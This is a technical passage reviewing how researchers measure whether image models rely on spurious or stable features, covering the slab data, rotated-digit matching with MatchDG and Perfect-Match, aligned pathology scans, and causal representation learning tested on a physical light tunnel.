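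Redrawing a feature can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of shuffled records that contain retired children. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) illustrates the problem with two strongly correlated features. The real data lie close to a diagonal, but the shuffled data fill the whole square, so the score depends largely on how the model behaves where it had no training data. In the noise-free slab data, all the features agree in every training example, and redrawing one makes them disagree in about half the cases. This is less of a problem for the version by Mahajan and colleagues, because a tenth of its examples already contain a contradiction.

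Borgonovo and colleagues propose drawing only values that are plausible given the other features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it measures only the information that a feature does not share with the others. If colour and shape always agreed, there would be no other plausible colour to draw, and a model that relied entirely on colour would appear not to rely on it. Unusual combinations are often the ones that matter for domain generalization, since a new domain may well contain them.

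### Nine training methods on the slab data

Mahajan and colleagues trained nine methods on the two training domains and tested them at p = 1, where the linear feature was useless. DANN, MMD and CORAL encourage the representation to have the same distribution in every domain, and CDANN, C-MMD and C-CORAL do this within each class. Perfect-Match paired examples from the same slab but different domains. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

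| Method | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 100.0% | 96.0% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 99.9% | 94.8% | 53.0% |
| MMD | 99.9% | 95.9% | 62.9% |
| CORAL | 99.9% | 96.0% | 63.1% |
| CDANN | 99.9% | 96.0% | 55.9% |
| C-MMD | 99.9% | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| C-CORAL | 99.9% | 96.0% | 64.7% |
| Random-Match | 100.0% | 96.1% | 59.5% |
| Perfect-Match | 99.9% | 97.8% | 77.8% |

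A model that used only the linear feature would score 100%, 95% and 50%, and ERM's results are close to these. The differences among the first eight methods are hard to interpret, because test accuracy often had a standard deviation of around five points across runs. Perfect-Match did much better, although its standard deviation was six points.

The setup favoured methods that align distributions within each class, since the slab feature has the same distribution in both training domains. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the linear feature first because it was simple, and that the alignment condition then did not push them to stop using it.

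However, Perfect-Match did not learn to use only the stable feature. A model that used only the slabs could not exceed about 90% in any domain without memorizing examples, but Perfect-Match scored 99.9% and 97.8% in training, so it evidently used both features. Its matching penalty discourages differences within a pair but does not forbid them. In the test domain, Perfect-Match scored 12 points below the 90% achievable with the slabs alone.

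### A mild shift and a large one

In their paper on privacy, Mahajan and colleagues used the same training domains but tested the models at p = 0.2 and p = 0.9. They compared accuracy with the randomized AUC for the linear feature and with membership inference, an attack that guesses which examples a model was trained on. They also trained an oracle on data with a constant in place of the linear feature, so it could learn only the slabs.

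Under the mild shift, ERM was more accurate than the oracle, although its lower randomized AUC showed that it relied more on the linear feature. Random-Match also had good accuracy and a low randomized AUC. Under the large shift, only the methods that relied on the slab feature remained accurate. A developer who had tested only at p = 0.2 would have preferred ERM to the oracle, which uses only the stable feature.

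The accuracy limits in the earlier table explain this. At p = 0.2, the oracle and a model that uses only the linear feature can each reach at most 90%, while a model that uses both features can reach 98%. At p = 0.9, the linear feature alone gives only 55%. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that accuracy in a new domain reflects stable features only when the shift is extreme. How extreme it must be depends on the noise in the stable feature. If one slab in five had been misleading instead of one in ten, a model that used only the linear feature would have matched the oracle at p = 0.4.

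### Colour on rotated digits

The privacy paper also includes an image experiment in which the program sets only the spurious feature, colour. Mahajan and colleagues trained models to recognize the ten digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees and tested them at 0 and 90 degrees. They coloured each image with probability 70%, using colours correlated with the digit. For a second test, they randomly gave each coloured image a different colour, which broke the correlation but left the shapes unchanged.

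They also measured attribute inference, an attack that tries to infer a property of an image from only the probabilities a model outputs for it. Here the property was whether the image was coloured, and the attacker was a small neural network trained for this purpose. The figures below are from the paper's table, and those in its text differ by up to about three points.

| Method | Accuracy at new angles | Accuracy with colours permuted | Success of attribute inference |
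|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2% | 25.3% | 97.7% |
| Random-Match | 96.8% | 28.9% | 83.0% |
| IRM | 95.4% | 25.4% | 97.9% |
| CSD | 96.6% | 42.9% | 92.4% |
| MatchDG | 95.5% | 25.5% | 95.3% |
| Perfect-Match | 95.7% | 93.4% | 69.9% |

The differences in the second column do not show up in the first, because changing the angle left the link between colour and digit intact. Models that had learned colour therefore did as well as a model that had learned shape.

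ERM, IRM and MatchDG each lost 70 points of accuracy, to within a tenth of a point, when the colours were permuted. Permuting the colours can affect only the coloured images, about 70% of the total, so these models must have classified almost every coloured image correctly before the change and almost none afterwards. Their remaining 25 points came from the uncoloured images, of which they classified about 84% correctly. They had therefore learned shape fairly well but did not use it when a colour was available. Testing only on coloured images would have suggested that they had learned no shape at all, while testing only on uncoloured images would have hidden their reliance on colour.

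Perfect-Match lost only 2.3 points. Its penalty discourages reliance on colour only if the two images in a pair differ in colour, so this success depends on how the pairs were coloured as well as on the method.

Mahajan and colleagues take 50% as the success rate of an attacker who guesses. But an attacker who always answered "coloured" would be right about 70% of the time if the attack data had the same proportion of coloured images. The attacker's 69.9% success rate against Perfect-Match is therefore probably no better than always answering "coloured", which makes Perfect-Match's result stronger than they suggest.

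Attribute inference does not rank the other methods by their reliance on colour. The attack was less successful against Random-Match than against CSD, yet Random-Match lost more accuracy when the colours changed. These results can differ because the attack tests whether the output reveals the presence of colour, while the permutation tests whether a wrong colour leads to a wrong answer. Random-Match's penalty may make coloured and grey versions of a digit harder to distinguish even when the model uses colour to choose the class.

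### How much reliance is too much

A model can rely on a spurious feature because it has learned badly or because the feature is useful in the training data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate these causes by comparing each model with the statistically optimal classifier. They generate a core feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time and a correlated shortcut feature that is usually less accurate. They record the model's decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features' values. Their reliance score is 1 if the decisions follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Subtracting the optimal classifier's score from the model's gives the excess reliance, which they call shortcut bias.

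In experiments with two synthetic features, a network could rely more on the less accurate one if it was easier to extract, for instance because it had a larger numerical range. In one case the bias was 0.53. Linear models showed little bias, a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and the network relied more on the larger object's colour even when that colour was less accurate.

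The optimal classifier in this comparison is optimal for the training distribution. Someone who expects the shortcut to fail in a new domain needs a stricter standard. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) provides one, using six small problems in which the spurious features are shuffled among the test examples. Its oracle is a model trained in the ordinary way on data where those features are already random. In a problem modelled on cows and camels, the animal's features are a hundred times smaller than those of the background. ERM, IRM and two other methods misclassified 40 to 50% of the test examples, while the oracle made essentially no errors. The stable features were therefore sufficient for the task, and a standard learner could use them once the shortcut was gone.

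### Few features, chosen in advance

Success on such data can depend on details that have no counterpart in real data. Aubin and colleagues tested ANDMask, a method that updates a model only in directions on which most training domains agree. On a problem with five spurious features, ANDMask came close to the best possible result once there were about six domains. They then rotated the input so that no single coordinate contained a pure feature, which made the data more like the pixels of a photograph. ANDMask failed on the rotated data, while IRM did no worse than before.

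Researchers can also choose or alter a test to suit a method. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) introduced variants of two unit tests because the originals violated an assumption of one of its algorithms. This is a reasonable way to check whether an algorithm does what its theory predicts, but it gives no evidence that real data satisfy the assumption. The test of Perfect-Match on the slab data is similar, since the pairs it used came directly from the stable feature.

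Even a general conclusion, such as whether larger networks rely more on spurious features, can reverse when the design of the synthetic data changes. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, generated points in a plane from two binary variables and varied how hard one of them was to predict. Larger networks relied less on the spurious feature when the true boundary was complicated but a perfect classifier existed. They relied on it more when the classes overlapped, so that no classifier could be perfect, especially if few training examples broke the correlation.

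The features in all these experiments are also few and simple compared with those of a photograph, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to other data. Simulated scenes can be much richer, but Hofmeijer and colleagues point out that the results then depend on how faithful the simulation is. They also suggest that networks trained on simulated images may learn artefacts of the simulation. The experimenter would not know to redraw such an artefact, because it is not one of the features they specified.

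With real data, too, someone must suspect a feature before testing for it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests how well automated methods can identify such features, using a benchmark of 130 object-recognition models with 18 types of built-in reliance, such as on an object's colour or background. The strength of each reliance can be adjusted. A detection method is scored on whether it finds the built-in reliance, but a good score does not show that it would find one that arose in training and that nobody had thought to include.

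## Experiments where only pairs of images of the same object are known

An experimenter can randomize the slab feature but not the shape of a handwritten digit. However, an experimenter who rotates the digits knows which images show the same digit and can match them in pairs. In their paper on matching, Mahajan and colleagues use these pairs to test whether a representation keeps two images of the same digit close together when their angles differ.

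The test uses MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. Each rotation angle from 0 to 90 degrees, in steps of 15, is a domain. The models train on some or all of the angles from 15 to 75 degrees and are then tested on new images at 0 and 90 degrees, the hardest angles because they lie outside the training range. These data contain no shortcut like colour, so the only danger is that a model learns shape features that fail at new angles.

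### Three scores from a list of neighbours

Take a seven at 30 degrees and order all the sevens at 60 degrees by the distance of their representations from its own. One of them is the same seven, its true partner. The partner's rank is its position in this list, so it has rank 1 if no other seven is closer. Mahajan and colleagues summarize the ranks in three scores:

- Overlap is the percentage of true pairs in which the partner has rank 1.
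- Top-10 overlap is the percentage in which the partner is among the ten nearest.
- Mean rank is the average rank over all true pairs, so lower is better.

If Ω is the set of true pairs (j, k) and |Ω| is their number, then

mean rank = (1/|Ω|) × Σ rank_j(k), summed over all (j, k) in Ω.

Suppose there are four sevens, A to D, with these distances between their representations:

| | A at 60° | B at 60° | C at 60° | D at 60° | Rank of true partner |
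|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 30° | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B at 30° | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3 |
| C at 30° | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D at 30° | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 |

The overlap is 50% and the mean rank is (1 + 3 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.75, compared with 2.5 for a random order. The top-10 overlap is 100% whatever the distances, because there are only four candidates. All three scores depend only on the order of the distances, so halving every distance would not change them. It would halve the average distance between partners without making them easier to pick out.

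### How MatchDG finds pairs

Perfect-Match trains on the true pairs. MatchDG has to guess them from the class labels, in two phases:

1. Pair each image with a random image of the same class from another domain.
2. Train a network to draw the paired images together and push images of other classes away.
3. Every few passes through the data, replace each image's partner with the nearest image of the same class in the other domain, as measured by the current representation. Continue training on the new pairs.
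4. When this first phase ends, compute the pairs once more. Then train a new classifier from scratch, with a penalty on the distance between paired representations.

The loss in step 2, for a pair (j, k), is

−log [ exp(s(j,k)/τ) / ( exp(s(j,k)/τ) + Σ exp(s(j,i)/τ) ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, the sum runs over images i of other classes, and τ is a constant that Mahajan and colleagues set to 0.05. The loss is small when the two paired images are much more similar to each other than to images of other classes.

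This loss does not push any two sevens apart. The network can learn to distinguish barred sevens from plain ones only because step 3 stops pairing sevens at random. If similar shapes already lie slightly closer together, the new pairs will be more alike than random ones, and training on them strengthens the grouping by shape. The same loop could strengthen a grouping by stroke thickness.

Mahajan and colleagues left the classification loss out of the first phase so that it would not interfere with the matching. They did use some knowledge of pairs, however, because they decided when to stop that phase by its top-10 overlap on validation images, using partners they had made by altering those images.

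### How many partners it finds

The table gives the scores after the first phase, along with those of an ordinary ERM classifier. The first row gives the scores a random order would get, assuming about 200 candidates per class for MNIST and 1,000 for Fashion-MNIST.

| | MNIST overlap | MNIST top-10 | MNIST mean rank | Fashion overlap | Fashion top-10 | Fashion mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
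| Random order | 0.5% | 5% | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 500 |
| ERM | 15.8% | 48.8% | 27.4 | 2.1% | 11.1% | 224.3 |
| MatchDG, pairs never updated | 12.3% | 37.9% | 37.8 | 7.7% | 23.8% | 153.9 |
| MatchDG | 28.9% | 64.2% | 18.6 | 17.9% | 43.1% | 89.0 |
| MatchDG, started from true pairs | 47.4% | 83.8% | 6.2 | 56.2% | 87.2% | 7.3 |

ERM does much better than chance, although its training does not use pairs. MatchDG improves on ERM, and updating the pairs more than doubles the overlap on both data sets. Even so, most of MatchDG's pairs are wrong. Starting from the true pairs gives far better scores, so repeatedly updating the pairs from a random start does not reach the best available solution.

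Mean ranks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are not directly comparable, because the pools differ in size. If a fraction q of the other images in the class are closer to an image than its true partner is, the partner's expected rank among n candidates is 1 + (n − 1)q. MatchDG's mean ranks of 18.6 on MNIST and 89.0 on Fashion-MNIST both correspond to a q of about 9%, so it does about equally well on both relative to pool size. ERM's mean ranks of 27.4 and 224.3 correspond to q values of about 13% and 22%, a much smaller relative difference than between the ranks.

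Mahajan and colleagues also repeated the Fashion-MNIST experiment with 2,000 images per domain instead of 10,000. The mean rank fell from 224.3 to 36.1 for ERM and from 89.0 to 15.9 for MatchDG. The models had less data to learn from, so the better scores aren't evidence of better representations. Mean ranks are therefore comparable only when the pools of candidate images are the same size or when each rank is reported as a share of its pool.

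### Better pairs and better accuracy

Accuracy at 0 and 90 degrees depends heavily on how many angles the models have seen. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Data and training angles | ERM | IRM | Random-Match | MatchDG | Perfect-Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15 to 75° | 93.0% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| MNIST, 30, 45 and 60° | 76.2% | 75.7% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
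| MNIST, 30 and 45° | 59.7% | 59.5% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Fashion, 15 to 75° | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Fashion, 30, 45 and 60° | 36.1% | 37.8% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 54.0% |
| Fashion, 30 and 45° | 26.1% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |

MatchDG comes between Random-Match and Perfect-Match in every row, and its lead over ERM is larger when there are few angles. The lead disappears in an easier version of the task that uses all 70,000 digits and holds out one angle at a time, where ERM averages 98.0% and MatchDG 97.6%.

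To isolate the effect of the pairs, Mahajan and colleagues mixed true pairs with random ones. On MNIST with five training angles, accuracy was 93.4% with random pairs, 94.7% when three quarters of the pairs were true, and 96.0% when all were. MatchDG reached 95.1% with only 29% true pairs. Its wrong pairs are probably much better than random ones, since two different sevens with the same slant and bar still train the network to ignore the angle. Overlap counts such pairs as errors and so understates their quality. Part of the gain may also come from the extra unpaired images in MatchDG's training batches.

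### Where rank and accuracy disagree

The first-phase network only supplies pairs. A developer would deploy the classifier trained afterwards, and its scores show a different pattern. These are the results with five training angles.

| Final classifier | MNIST mean rank | MNIST accuracy | Fashion mean rank | Fashion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.4 | 93.0% | 224.3 | 77.9% |
| Random-Match | 75.5 | 93.4% | 420.0 | 77.0% |
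| MatchDG | 39.6 | 95.1% | 296.5 | 80.9% |
| Perfect-Match | 1.8 | 96.0% | 114.7 | 81.6% |

In their paper on privacy, Mahajan and colleagues report that Random-Match is more accurate in new domains than ERM and IRM but has a worse mean rank. They conclude that it does not learn stable features and that accuracy in a new domain can be misleading. They also found that mean rank agreed with the success of privacy attacks. Random-Match's accuracy advantage over ERM is only about two points with three MNIST angles, and it reverses on Fashion-MNIST with five angles. The difference in mean rank is much larger.

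A poor mean rank can also arise because a network gives all images of a class the same output. Mahajan and colleagues measure distances at the final classification layer, which has one number per class. A classifier that never makes a mistake could give every seven the same ten numbers. The true partner would then be no closer than any other seven, and the mean rank would be at chance. Random-Match pushes a network in this direction because it draws together arbitrary sevens, with or without a bar.

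The results for MatchDG fit this explanation. Its final classifier has a worse mean rank than ERM on both data sets, although it is two to three points more accurate. Even Perfect-Match, which is trained on the true pairs, has a mean rank of 114.7 on Fashion-MNIST, worse than the 89.0 of MatchDG's first phase. A high mean rank can therefore mean that a model doesn't encode shape, or only that it has discarded differences in shape that don't affect the label.

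### What a low mean rank leaves open

A low mean rank is also ambiguous. For example, a representation could be a single number, the total amount of ink in the image. Rotation barely changes this number, and few sevens have exactly the same amount of ink. If rotation preserved it perfectly, the true partner would nearly always come first and the mean rank would be close to 1, even though the representation contains no information about where the ink is. Stroke thickness would also help identify the partner, though less well, and so would colour if both images in a pair had the same colour.

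Mean rank therefore measures whether a representation keeps images of the same object together across domains, and any property that the rotation leaves unchanged can keep them together. Like a probe, mean rank does not show that the classifier uses what the representation encodes.

The scores in these tables also come from the training angles. The theorem behind matching does not rule out a network that memorizes how to undo each training rotation, and such a network would have a perfect mean rank. The accuracies suggest that a milder form of this problem does occur. Perfect-Match has the true pairs in every experiment, but its accuracy on MNIST falls from 96.0% with five training angles to 80.4% with two. Training on pairs of the same digit at 30 and 45 degrees evidently isn't enough for a network to recognize that digit reliably at 90. Computing the rank between a training angle and a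 new one would be a more demanding test.

### The same tissue under several scanners

Some real data do contain true pairs. For example, a laboratory can scan one slide of tissue on several scanners and align the images. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) describes two such collections. SCORPION has 480 tissue samples, each imaged on five scanners. PLISM combines seven scanners with 13 staining protocols, giving 91 versions with 16,278 aligned locations in each. The differently stained versions come from consecutive slices of the tissue, so those pairs show neighbouring cells and match only approximately.

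*HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports top-10 scores on PLISM for several pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained once and reused for many tasks. With the paper's own model, also called HERO, the partner image was among the ten nearest in 79.3% of cases when the scanner changed, 42.4% when the stain changed and 28.0% when both changed. Some of the extra difficulty with stains may come from the tissue itself.

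The results also show why rank is more informative than raw similarity, which doesn't account for how similar unrelated tissue is. Two older models, UNI and Phikon-v2, had almost the same average cosine similarity between partners (0.55 and 0.56), but when the scanner changed, the partner ranked in the top ten 53.2% of the time for UNI and only 6.4% for Phikon-v2.

A model's score depends on which candidates are used as well as how many. Filiot and colleagues cut each SCORPION patch into 16 tiles and included the neighbouring tiles among the candidates. These look nearly identical to the correct match, so a model succeeds only if its features are insensitive to the scanner but still capture fine detail. The same model would score higher if the candidates were drawn at random from other organs.

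Developers can also train on such pairs, as Perfect-Match does with digits. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adapts existing pathology models using the aligned PLISM images. But even with real pairs, similar representations do not guarantee a reliable classifier. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) trains small networks to imitate large ones at recognizing dividing cells. On an unseen scanner, the F1 score showed a failure that the similarity of the representations did not. F1 reflects both missed cells and false alarms at the threshold in use.

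### Making pairs by altering images

Most data sets don't show the same object in two domains, so developers create a matching image by altering the one they have, which is called augmentation. Mahajan and colleagues' MDGHybrid adds a second penalty to MatchDG, on the distance between the representations of an image and its altered copy. They tested it on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, holding out one style at a time. The alterations were random crops, horizontal flips, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. With the smaller of two standard networks, average accuracy was 81.7% for ERM, 83.2% for MatchDG and 84.4% for MDGHybrid.

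An image and its altered copy are a true pair because they show the same object, but they differ only in cropping, flipping and colour. None of these changes turns a photograph of a dog into a sketch of the same dog, which is the kind of change the model will have to handle. A developer could compute a mean rank from the copies on any image data set, but a good score would show only that the representation is stable under cropping, flipping and colour changes. To match photographs with sketches, MDGHybrid still relies on the pairs that MatchDG infers.

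The formal definition has the same restriction. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) explains that *counterfactual invariance* is always invariance to a particular variable Z, which someone has to choose. The representation must stay the same when Z changes and everything else about the example is held fixed. The paper also gives an example with text reviews in which adding altered copies to the training data does not produce a robust classifier.

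*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) builds a small number of image pairs that differ in one explicitly chosen attribute: the colour of a digit, the background behind a bird, or the gender of a person whose hair colour the model must classify. These pairs can correct a shortcut the developer already suspects.

The developer must also judge whether an alteration leaves the stable feature unchanged. Turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a pair made this way would train the model to ignore the difference between 6s and 9s. Flipping a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side, which may not matter for detecting pneumonia but would matter for identifying a patient whose heart really is on the right.

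Rescanning a slide requires fewer such judgements. A second scanner changes the sharpness, noise and colour, including in ways that nobody has listed, without changing the tissue. But anything determined before scanning, such as how thickly the hospital cut the tissue, is the same in both images, like the metal token in a recoloured X-ray.

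## A test on a real apparatus whose causes are known

Matched pairs do not show which of an object's properties a representation has learned. Testing this requires the true values of the latent features, which researchers usually get by generating the images with a program. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) got these values for real photographs by taking pictures inside a machine whose settings they controlled.

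Gamella and colleagues used the machine to test causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables and the causal relations among them from data such as images. Methods in this field often come with an identifiability theorem, and developers mostly test them on synthetic data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the machine's settings.

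### Five settings and a camera

The machine is a light tunnel, a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarizers. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, each from 0 to 255, and the polarizer angles θ₁ and θ₂. The camera takes images, and other sensors measure infrared and visible light at three positions, the current that the light source draws, and each polarizer's angle.

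The polarizers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where the constant β₀ accounts for the light that gets through even when the polarizers are crossed. This dimming depends only on the difference between the angles. But reflections off the polarizer frames form a ring around the image that shows where each polarizer is, so different settings produce different images.

This matches the basic set-up of causal representation learning, in which a few causally related factors, hidden from the method, produce complicated observations. However, the causal relations among the five settings are artificial, because Gamella and colleagues drew the values from their own causal models. Only the step from settings to measurements is physical, so the benchmark tests only the assumptions about that step.

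They also ran two controls. In the first, they trained a small network to predict the settings from 5,000 images labelled with the true values. It reached an R² of 0.976 on 500 other images, so the images do contain the information.

In the second, they replaced the tunnel with a deterministic simulator, which uses physical formulas for the sensors and a small neural network for the images. The same settings always give the same simulated image, whereas real images vary because the light source flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise. The relative strength of this noise depends on the polarizers. If a method succeeds on the simulated images but fails on the real ones, some difference between the two must be the cause.

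### Scoring the factors and the graph

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single numbers in a representation match single factors. For d factors z₁ to z_d and d learned numbers ẑ₁ to ẑ_d,

MCC = max over π of (1/d) × Σ |corr(z_j, ẑ_π(j))|,

where π is a one-to-one matching of factors to numbers and the sum runs over all the factors. If the best matching of two factors gives correlations of 0.9 and −0.7, the MCC is 0.8. The sign is ignored because a number that falls as the red light brightens measures red just as well as one that rises.

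MCC can be high even when every learned number mixes two factors. Suppose the factors are independent with equal variance, and each learned number is one factor plus half of another. Each learned number then has a correlation of 1/√1.25 with its main factor, so the MCC is 0.89. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, prove that MCC approaches 1 for mixtures like this as the factors become more strongly correlated. By their formula, if the two factors in each mixture have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the representation is just as mixed.

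The structural Hamming distance (SHD) scores the recovered causal graph by counting the arrows between factors that appear in either it or the true graph but not in both, so an arrow pointing the wrong way counts as two errors. Gamella and colleagues used it to score a method that gives each arrow a strength. They kept only the strongest arrows, as many as the true graph has. Each wrong arrow therefore means that a true one is missing, and the SHD is twice the number of wrong arrows. A developer who did not know the true graph could not choose how many arrows to keep this way.

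A correct graph does not prove that the factors are right. In their paper on representations as measurements, Yao and colleagues simulated 100 cases in which one of three learned variables mixed two true ones. A standard algorithm still found the correct graph in 77 of them.

### Contrastive learning on real and simulated images

The first method learns to distinguish images taken under normal conditions from those taken after an intervention on one factor. Its theory assumes that the factors follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise and that the same factor values always produce the same image. Gamella and colleagues designed their experiment to satisfy the first assumption. They collected 10,000 images under normal conditions and 10,000 for each of five interventions. Each intervention shifted the average of one setting.

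| | MCC (higher is better) | SHD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated images | 0.891 | 2.0 |

On the simulated images, the method got one arrow wrong in each of five runs. On the real images, it got nearly four wrong on average, and the graphs differed greatly from run to run. Adjusting the training settings did not help much. The best of 54 combinations reached an average of only 0.36.

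The simulated result, an MCC of 0.89, is good but not perfect. The half-and-half example above would get the same score with independent factors, and the tunnel's settings were correlated, which can raise the score further.

Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in image formation. They suggest that the method depends on detecting interventions from the latent variables, a delicate statistical task that noise could make too hard. But the simulator also smooths out some of the fine reflections from the polarizer frames, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Averaging many photographs taken at the same settings would remove most of the noise and keep the reflections.

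### Two methods that also fail in simulation

The multiview method takes several kinds of measurement of the same event and is designed to recover the factors they share. Gamella and colleagues paired the images, which depend on all five settings, with three other views. One view combines the current and the first two light sensors, which depend only on the colours. The other two views are the two angle sensors, taken separately. They scored recovery by the R² of a regression that predicts each setting from the learned representation, averaged over the two views in a pair. The figures below are for one training configuration, averaged over three runs.

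| Images paired with | Shared settings | Red | Green | Blue | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light sensors | Red, green, blue | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| First angle sensor | θ₁ | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Second angle sensor | θ₂ | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The method recovered the colours fairly well. The 0.64 for θ₂ in the first row is not necessarily an error, because the settings were correlated and the colours alone partly predict the angle.

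It failed on the polarizer angles, which should have been easier than the colours. An angle sensor's reading is almost exactly proportional to the angle, whereas different colour settings can give similar readings on the light sensors, which violates an assumption of the theory. Gamella and colleagues looked at each view separately and found that the network for the angle sensor had learned the angle but the network for the images had not, so the averages of 0.38 combine a success and a failure.

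The image network is capable of recovering the angles, since the same architecture reached an R² of 0.993 on them when trained with the true values. Gamella and colleagues conjecture that the colours are easier to find because an image stores red, green and blue in separate channels. The method did about equally badly on the simulated data, so noise does not explain the failure.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of images and a label at each step for which factor, if any, the experimenters have just reset. In the sequence of 100,000 images, the brightness of the red light and the angle of the first polarizer drifted at random. The green light's brightness followed the red's, and the blue's followed the green's. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red and away from it otherwise.

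CITRIS assigns groups of learned numbers to factors. It is scored with a network that predicts every factor from every group, and the R² should be near 1 for a factor's own group and near 0 for the others. On real images, the average R² for the factors' own groups was 0.092 and the highest for any other group was 0.620. On simulated images, the corresponding values were 0.120 and 0.636. The settings of the test images were independent, so correlation between factors cannot explain the high values. The representation evidently encoded at least one factor fairly well, but in a group that CITRIS had not assigned to that factor.

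### What the failures establish

Gamella and colleagues distinguish two explanations for a failure. The data may violate the theorem's assumptions, or training may not find the solution the theorem describes, since such theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. They attribute the contrastive method's failure to violated assumptions. They could not tell the explanations apart for the other two methods, because both failed even when the simulator removed the noise.

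Gamella and colleagues also describe problems with reproducibility. Many methods had no public, documented code, which limited the choice of what to test, and small decisions about preprocessing or network design had large effects. The contrastive method, for instance, failed whenever the random terms in the causal model did not have a mean of zero, which a developer could not check if the factors were latent. To rule out their own mistakes, they first replicated each method's original synthetic experiments and consulted some of the methods' developers. After discussions with other researchers, they later corrected the paper to clarify that different settings do give different images and fix a statement about R².

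They caution that only failure on the tunnel is informative. A method meant for many real systems should be able to handle one this simple, but success would not show that it could handle chest X-rays. Failure counts against a method in the form a practitioner would find it, but does not refute the theorem behind it.

### Richer simulations and later uses of the tunnel

The rendered scenes in *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also had no noise, and recovery was still poor. On three kinds of image, a network trained with the true factors had an average MCC of 0.99, while the best method trained without them reached 0.58. Three of the four methods trained without the true factors still had an average R² above 0.8. They captured most of the information about the factors but did not separate it into one number per factor.

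Chen and colleagues point out that the scenes did not meet every method's assumptions. The best method needs more than twice as many domains as there are factors that vary between them, but the data had only four domains, one for each camera view. When they generated a scene with enough domains, the method's MCC clearly improved. In a separate experiment, they gave the method wrong domain labels, and its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

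Work from 2026 still relies mainly on generated data to test recovery. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses scenes from *CausalVerse* because true factors are hard to obtain for real data. In one task, its contrastive method had an R² of 0.92 but an MCC of 0.36. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) exactly recovered the causal graph of four latent variables from 10,000 generated images of balls, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) also tests its theorems on synthetic data.

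Other recent papers use the light tunnel for different tasks. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results at finding the causal graph from variables that the tunnel measures directly. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the data set of Gamella and colleagues to estimate how the red light affects one of the light sensors. Both papers work with relevant variables that are already columns in a table, so good results do not show that a method could find them in an image. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) comes closer to the problem of stable features. It creates different domains by intervening on the tunnel, and in one experiment it fits linear probes to fixed image representations from CLIP, a pretrained model.

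### A representation as a measuring instrument

Correlated factors predict one another, so a high R² for the wrong factor need not mean contamination. Yao and colleagues address this by treating a representation as a set of proxy measurements. They use a measurement model to specify which latent variables each part of the representation should depend on. A part measures red exclusively if red is the only latent variable it depends on.

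If a part measures only red, it gives no further information about green once we know the true value of red. Yao and colleagues therefore test, for every part and every latent variable, whether the two are independent given all the other latent variables. Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), counts the tests whose results contradict the measurement model, so a lower score is better.

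Suppose a representation has one part, which should measure only the first of three latent variables. The measurement model then predicts one dependence and two independences. At a significance level of 0.05, each test of a true independence gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. If the tests never miss a real dependence, the expected score of a perfect representation is at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

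In general, if α is the significance level and β is the chance of detecting a real dependence, the expected score of a perfect representation is at most

α × (number of predicted independences) + (1 − β) × (number of predicted dependences).

With β = 0.8, the limit in the example rises to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A representation with five parts, each measuring one of the tunnel's five settings, has 20 predicted independences. With β = 1, even a perfect representation of this kind could average a score of 1, which would be a bad sign in the small example.

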